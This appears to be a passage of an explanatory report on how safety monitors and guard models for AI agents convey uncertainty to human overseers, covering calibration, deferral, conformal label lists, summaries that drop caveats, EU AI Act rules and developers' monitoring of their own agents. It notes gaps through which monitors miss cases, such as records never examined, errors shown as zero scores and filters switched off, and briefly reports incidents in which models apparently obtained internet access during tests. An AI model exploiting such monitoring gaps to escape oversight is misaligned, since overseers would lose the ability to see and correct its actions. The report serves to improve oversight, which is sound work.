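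Deferral helps only if a model makes most of its mistakes when its confidence is low. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested this with six language models that judged whether content was safe. One of them, Qwen2.5-32B, misjudged 13.6% of a random half of the cases, but only 4.4% of the half in which it was most confident. The error rate was still 4.9% when the researchers selected the most confident half within each dataset, so the improvement did not come just from picking cases from the easier datasets. All six models made fewer errors on the half in which they were most confident, but Llama-3.1-8B still misjudged 33.2% of those cases, down from 46.4%.

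A company also has to choose the threshold before it knows what the live cases will look like. *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested guard models on new formats, such as a log of an agent's actions instead of a single message. Every openly available guard in the study had an expected calibration error above 30% on at least one new format.

The researchers trained their own guard, UniGuard, on 1,000 safety cases, each written in several formats. During training, they compared the guard's confidence in one version of a case with the average probability it assigned to the right label in the other versions. If the difference was more than 0.05, they squared the excess and multiplied it by 0.2 for overconfidence or 0.1 for underconfidence to get the penalty. For example, if the guard is 95% confident about an agent's log but assigns the right label an average probability of only 70%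 in the other versions, the difference of 0.25 exceeds the tolerance by 0.20, and the penalty is 0.2 × 0.20² = 0.008.

The researchers then set a confidence threshold on familiar formats so that the guard would decide at least 80% of cases itself. They applied the same procedure to a version of the guard trained without the calibration penalty, and tested both on three new benchmarks. F1 in the table combines PPV with the share of unsafe cases caught, and covers only the cases that the guard decided itself:

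| Benchmark | Decided by calibrated guard | Decided by uncalibrated guard | F1, calibrated | F1, uncalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench (agents' actions) | 73% | 34% | 75.0 | 87.5 |
| PolicyGuardBench (breaches of set policies) | 78% | 42% | 67.2 | 79.9 |
| DynaBench (custom rules) | 76% | 41% | 82.3 | 85.4 |

If a company planned to have people review a fifth of cases, the calibrated guard would send them 22% to 27%, and the uncalibrated one 58% to 66%. Calibration therefore made the workload much more predictable. But the calibrated guard made more mistakes on the cases it decided itself, partly because those cases were harder. The comparison doesn't show which guard would make fewer mistakes if both decided the same share of cases.

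A company can also defer when its filter gives no score. In *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026), researchers at Microsoft considered services whose privacy rules stop staff from reading what users write. They used labelled data from elsewhere to train a second model to estimate the chance that a guard's verdict was right. They tested this on 13 datasets with three guards, each time leaving the tested dataset out of the training data.

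If a company had accepted every verdict, 33% to 44% would have been wrong, depending on the guard. If it accepted only those that the best second model rated most likely to be right, it could keep 37.5% to 52.0% of all verdicts with an error rate of 15%, or 23.8% to 36.1% with an error rate of 10%. These error rates are much lower, but one mistake in every seven or ten automatic decisions is still a lot.

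The second model's probabilities were poorly calibrated on new data, with an ECE of about 21% at best. Faulkner and colleagues conclude that people can use them to rank verdicts but shouldn't read them as estimates of accuracy. The researchers could see where the error rate reached 15% because they knew the true labels. The services they have in mind can't read their users' messages, so they would have to set the threshold on other data and hope it carries over.

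Another model can review the uncertain cases. *SafeLens* (Nahin, Askari and colleagues, 2026) describes a video filter that screens most videos quickly and passes the ones it can't classify reliably to a slower model that reasons about them. The second model should have different weaknesses from the first, because a guard model that reasons again about the same text usually repeats its mistakes.

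The overseer should also know how many cases the monitor decided alone and how often those decisions were wrong, no matter who receives the deferred cases. Reviewers who see only the deferred cases can't find this out, so the company also needs to give them a random sample of the automatic decisions.

### Lists of possible labels

A monitor can replace the score with a short list of labels that contains the right one in, say, 90% of cases. This method, called conformal prediction, works with any model, even one with badly calibrated scores.

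Suppose a filter sorts messages into harassment, threats, spam and permitted content. Reviewers label 99 messages. For each one, the system subtracts the filter's score for the right label from 1, so a high value means the filter did badly. It then takes the 90th smallest of the 99 values, say 0.85. For a new message, it lists every label with a score of at least 0.15, which is 1 minus 0.85. If the scores are 0.60 for harassment, 0.25 for a threat, 0.10 for permitted and 0.05 for spam, the list is "harassment or threat".

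This works because, if the new message comes from the same source as the other 99, its value is equally likely to fall in any of 100 places in the order. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of falling in the first 90, and when it does, the list includes the right label. The guarantee fails if the new messages differ from the old ones, for example because users have changed how they write.

The guarantee is also easy to misread. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) notes that some applied papers describe it as a personalised measure of uncertainty, when it is an average over many cases. Suppose nine-tenths of messages are plainly worded and the rest are sarcastic. If the lists contain the right label for 97% of the plain messages but only 27% of the sarcastic ones, the average is still 90%. A moderator who reads "90% guaranteed" beside a sarcastic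 message will trust the list far too much.

Rare harms create a more serious problem. If 1% of messages are harmful, a filter whose list always contains only "safe" includes the right label 99% of the time but never catches a harmful message. A company can avoid this by calibrating the list separately on harmful messages, so that the guarantee applies to them too, but it needs enough confirmed examples of each kind of harm.

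Stronger guarantees require longer lists of labels. In a test by Akhavan Attar and colleagues on photographs in 100 classes, one standard method needed an average of 3.2 labels to include the right one 90% of the time, 6.9 for 95% and 25.8 for 99%. Their improved version still needed 22.9 for 99%. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared such lists with the labels that several medical experts chose for the same images. The lists reliably included the true class but often added unlikely ones.

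Experiments with people have given mixed results. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, randomly assigned 450 people to identify objects in photographs, emotions in online comments or types of names in sentences. Some got no help, some saw the model's three most likely labels, and some saw a conformal list. The conformal lists made people more accurate than the lists of three on every task, with 59.1% accuracy compared with 55.4% on the emotion task.

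Both kinds of list included the right label about equally often, but the conformal lists were shorter on average. People did best when the list had only one label. Conformal lists didn't consistently save time. On two of the three tasks, the model alone was more accurate than people with its help.

In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) gave 600 people a harder task, with 1,000 possible labels. People did worse with conformal lists than with ordinary predictions and their scores when the photographs were ordinary, but the lists helped when the researchers had blurred the photographs or covered them with artificial snow and frost. The number of labels may explain some of the difference from the first experiment, because a conformal list could now contain more than 100 labels. Conformal lists therefore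 seem most useful when there are few labels to choose from, or when the model's ordinary scores have become unreliable.

Restricting people to the list can improve their accuracy further. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023), 2,751 people made about 194,000 guesses about images. Those who had to choose a label from the list did better than those who could also choose one outside it. That restriction would be a poor design for safety oversight, where a person may be most useful for noticing what the model got wrong.

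A monitor can reasonably use a conformal list to show what kind of problem an alert may concern. The list doesn't show how likely each label is, so it can't replace a count such as "37 of 100 checked".

### How uncertainty disappears on the way up

Most of the people who act on a monitor's results never see its alerts. They read summaries, and each summary tends to leave out some of the uncertainty. James March and Herbert Simon called this "uncertainty absorption" in their 1958 book *Organizations*. It happens when someone draws a conclusion from evidence and passes on only the conclusion. The next reader can't judge whether the conclusion is right and has to trust the person who drew it. The results of the password monitor might change like this:

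| Author | Wording | What has disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | 37 of 100 randomly checked alerts were real, 29 of them level 1 | Nothing yet |
| Team leader | About 150 of last week's 400 alerts were real | The sample and the interval |
| Head of security | Agents used passwords without permission 150 times last week | The missed cases, and the fact that nobody has read most of the 400 |
| Board paper | 150 security breaches last week | The severity |

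No author in this chain lied, and each summary is easier to read than the one before. The same thing happened in Robert Dillon's arrest in Florida, where a similarity score was described as an identification by the time it reached the judge.

March and Simon recognised that organisations can't pass all their evidence to everyone. But a company can require certain details to accompany a number every time it is reported. "37 of 100 checked" is barely longer than "37%", and a board member who reads it can at least ask about the 300 that weren't checked. This is a sensible precaution, but its effect on real organisations is unproven.

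US intelligence agencies try to convey uncertainty in two parts. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets their standards for analysis, distinguishes the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the basis for judging it. An analyst might think an attack likely but have low confidence because the judgement depends on a single informant. The directive forbids analysts from stating both in the same sentence, so that readers don't confuse them.

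The distinction between a likelihood and confidence in that likelihood is also useful for a monitor. Suppose reviewers confirmed 40 of 100 alerts in one band last week, and 2 of 5 in another band last spring, before the company upgraded its agents. The likelihood is 40% in both cases, but an overseer should have much less confidence in the second figure, because its interval is 12% to 77%, compared with 31% to 50% for the first, and its sample is out of date.

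The word "confidence" can be misread. In machine learning, it usually means the score, which expresses likelihood, but an intelligence analyst who moves to a safety team may read "high confidence" as a statement about the quality of the evidence. A label such as "based on 100 recent checks" avoids the ambiguity.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act includes rules meant to ensure that people can interpret the output of "high-risk" AI systems. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes police face recognition and hiring decisions, but not ordinary content moderation.

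Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the expected accuracy, the metrics used to measure it and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. A change in the base rate is arguably such a circumstance, since it can sharply lower the PPV.

Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand its limitations, interpret its output correctly, override its decisions and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output. If a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this rule for police and border authorities where it would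 be disproportionate, so the rule may not prevent arrests like Dillon's.

These requirements were due to apply to most high-risk uses from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses the Act lists, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

The two articles support most parts of the alert in general terms, but don't require a PPV, an interval or an estimate of misses. A developer might explain a score thoroughly in the manual but display only "0.93". The explanation may then not reach the person who needs it, like the linked definitions in the experiment on intelligence reports.

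### What AI developers report about their own monitors

AI companies now use monitors to watch their own agents. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents reads both their actions and their reasoning. Within 30 minutes of an interaction ending, it assigns a category and severity level and alerts staff to suspicious cases. It had examined tens of millions of records and sent about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, but none at the highest level.

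Staff can use the category and severity level to see what kind of problem to look for and how urgent it may be. But 1,000 alerts could include 900 real problems or 50, depending on the monitor's positive predictive value (PPV). Having no alerts at the highest level is reassuring only if the monitor would have caught a case that severe.

An alert or weekly summary should also state which records the monitor examined, because a search can miss incidents in records it doesn't cover. Anthropic has described this happening in a search of transcripts from tests in which its models had internet access. In August 2026, while gathering transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator, staff found a set that the first search had left out, which revealed a fourth incident, from January. Checking a random sample of unflagged transcripts from the first search would not have helped, because the missing ones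 weren't in it.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again. That is one incident in about 120 million transcripts, so checking a few thousand unflagged transcripts could not give a useful estimate of how many incidents the search missed.

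For events this rare, a company can test whether its monitor detects known cases. Finding four out of four is encouraging, but by Wilson's formula it is consistent with a detection rate as low as 51%. Known cases may also be easier to detect than unknown ones.

A monitor can also produce no alerts because someone has switched it off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, meant only for internal use, that stopped the filters from blocking harmful biological content and from logging flagged messages, so reviewers received no alerts from these chats. Anthropic later had a model examine the human side of the chats, and it marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from the company's own teams.

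A display should therefore distinguish "examined and not flagged" from "not examined". OpenAI tells developers that its moderation service can return an error instead of scores when it checks a chatbot's conversation. A program that converts errors to zeros would show unchecked messages as the safest. The service also examines what an AI agent sends to and receives from its tools, but not the tools' names or descriptions.

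Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how monitoring has since expanded to most other internal uses of the company's most advanced agents. An overseer would still need to know which uses are not monitored.

### Would fuller alerts overload reviewers?

A reviewer with hundreds of alerts a day may not have time to read seven pieces of information about each one. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that people need time to process a list of labels, which could explain why the lists didn't consistently speed up decisions.

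However, the event, PPV, sample, versions and estimate of misses are the same for all 400 transcripts in the band, so a reviewer can read them once at the start of a shift. Only the severity and the evidence differ from case to case. The line beside each transcript could be as short as "Password used without permission. 37 of 100 checked were real. Level 2. See lines 212–230."

The most important details should be in that line, not behind a link, since many people won't click. The interval could go in either place, but there is little reason to hide it, because ranges did not seem to confuse students much in the tornado experiment.

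Checking transcripts takes more time than reading the alerts. If a transcript takes ten minutes to read, checking 100 flagged and 500 unflagged ones takes 100 hours. A small company could check fewer transcripts and accept much wider intervals. If it confirmed 11 out of 30 flagged transcripts, the PPV would still be about 37%, and the interval of 22% to 54% would be enough to show that 0.93 was not the chance of a real problem.

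### Does an old PPV apply to a new model?

A PPV measured on one model's transcripts may be wrong for its successor, which may misuse passwords more rarely or in ways that the monitor doesn't detect. The results for UniGuard and CorrectGuard show how badly confidence scores can fail on unfamiliar data. But this is also a reason to distrust the raw score, which comes from the same monitor and doesn't indicate that anything has changed.

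When the company introduces a new model, the alert should say "No checks yet for this model. Previous model: 37 of 100." Reviewers can then check the new model's first alerts. If they confirm 3 of the first 30, the PPV is 10%, with an interval of 3% to 26%. The interval excludes 37%, so 30 checks are enough to show that the old figure probably no longer applies. A smaller change, such as a fall from 37% to 30%, would take many more checks to detect.

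Reviewers have to read a fresh sample of unflagged transcripts as well as the alerts, because the PPV could stay at 37% while the new model misuses passwords in ways the monitor never flags.
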